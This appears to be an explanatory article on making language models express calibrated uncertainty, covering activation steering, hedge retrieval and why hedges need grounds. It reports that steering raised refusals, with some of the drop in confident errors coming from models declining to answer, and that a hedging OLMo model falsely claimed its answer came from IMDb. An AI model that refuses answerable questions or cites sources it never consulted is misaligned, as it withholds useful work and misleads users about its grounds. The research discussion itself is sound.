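Confident errors fell by a fifth to two-fifths, while correct answers fell by at most about two percentage points. Ji and colleagues wanted models to express doubt instead of refusing, but refusals rose for every model. For Llama 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the reduction in confident errors came from fewer wrong answers overall, mostly because the models declined to answer more often. For the other two models, more than half of the reduction came from hedges added to wrong answers.

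A direction extracted from one set of questions also worked on another. One extracted from TriviaQA reduced Llama 8B's confident errors on Natural Questions from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent, the same reduction as one extracted from Natural Questions itself. Adding a random direction of the same size reduced them only to 35.2 per cent. On TriviaQA, however, the random direction produced about three-quarters as much improvement as the extracted one, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any way. All the answers were about a sentence long, and the method requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial services don't have.

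### Softer words without better grounds

These methods mainly change how strongly a model states a claim. They don't give it better evidence for the claim or a source that the user can check. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, retrieves suitable hedges from a list, not evidence about the question. It then has a model rewrite the answer around those hedges, with the instruction "we are only adjusting the tone".

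Asking a model to hedge can lead it to cite a source it hasn't consulted. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, the untrained OLMo model was told to express uncertainty about the director of *Two of Us*. It replied that the director was John Henderson "according to IMDb", the online film database, but that it couldn't confirm this with absolute certainty. The model was answering from memory and had not looked at IMDb. The answer sounded more careful because of the hedge, but the false attribution also gave the reader a new reason to believe it.

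*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* includes "Ken Noda's age at the time of the invitation was reportedly 20" among its training sentences as an example of moderate confidence. A model trained on such sentences may learn to write "reportedly" when its answers vary somewhat, whether or not it has seen a report.

Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs to identify why it is unsure before it can choose a suitable hedge. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant by X" can clarify the question, while a user who reads "I do not recall X" needs to look elsewhere. A single confidence score can't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to sound doubtful by following a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, without using its own confidence. A model that follows this rule could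 score well on PopQA, where many of the people are obscure, and fail on a question about a famous person's little-known brother.

Developers could use the system's logs to train a model to express its grounds for a claim as well as its confidence. A training example would use "The page I found gives 1879" only if the system had opened such a page, and "I think it was 1879" if the model was relying on training alone. From the first wording, the user would learn that the system had found the date on a page, which even a more accurate choice between "likely" and "very likely" would not show.

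### Whether hedging makes answers less useful

Many users want a direct answer, and a model that qualifies every sentence is tiring to read and can seem incompetent. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this objection, particularly for work such as coding and writing, where people want to move quickly. They reply that a model can express doubt only about the part that needs checking, such as one date in a biography or one line of a program, and state the rest plainly.

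The reply depends on the model's hedges varying with its confidence, and on that confidence being related to its accuracy. Suppose a model gives a historian 100 dates, 20 of them wrong, and she has time to check 20. If it hedges every date, the hedges don't help her choose which to check, and checking 20 at random would find about four errors. If it hedges only 20 dates and 12 of those are wrong, she finds 12 errors by checking them and can read the other 80 dates without interruption. She will probably miss the remaining eight errors, because the model stated those dates plainly.
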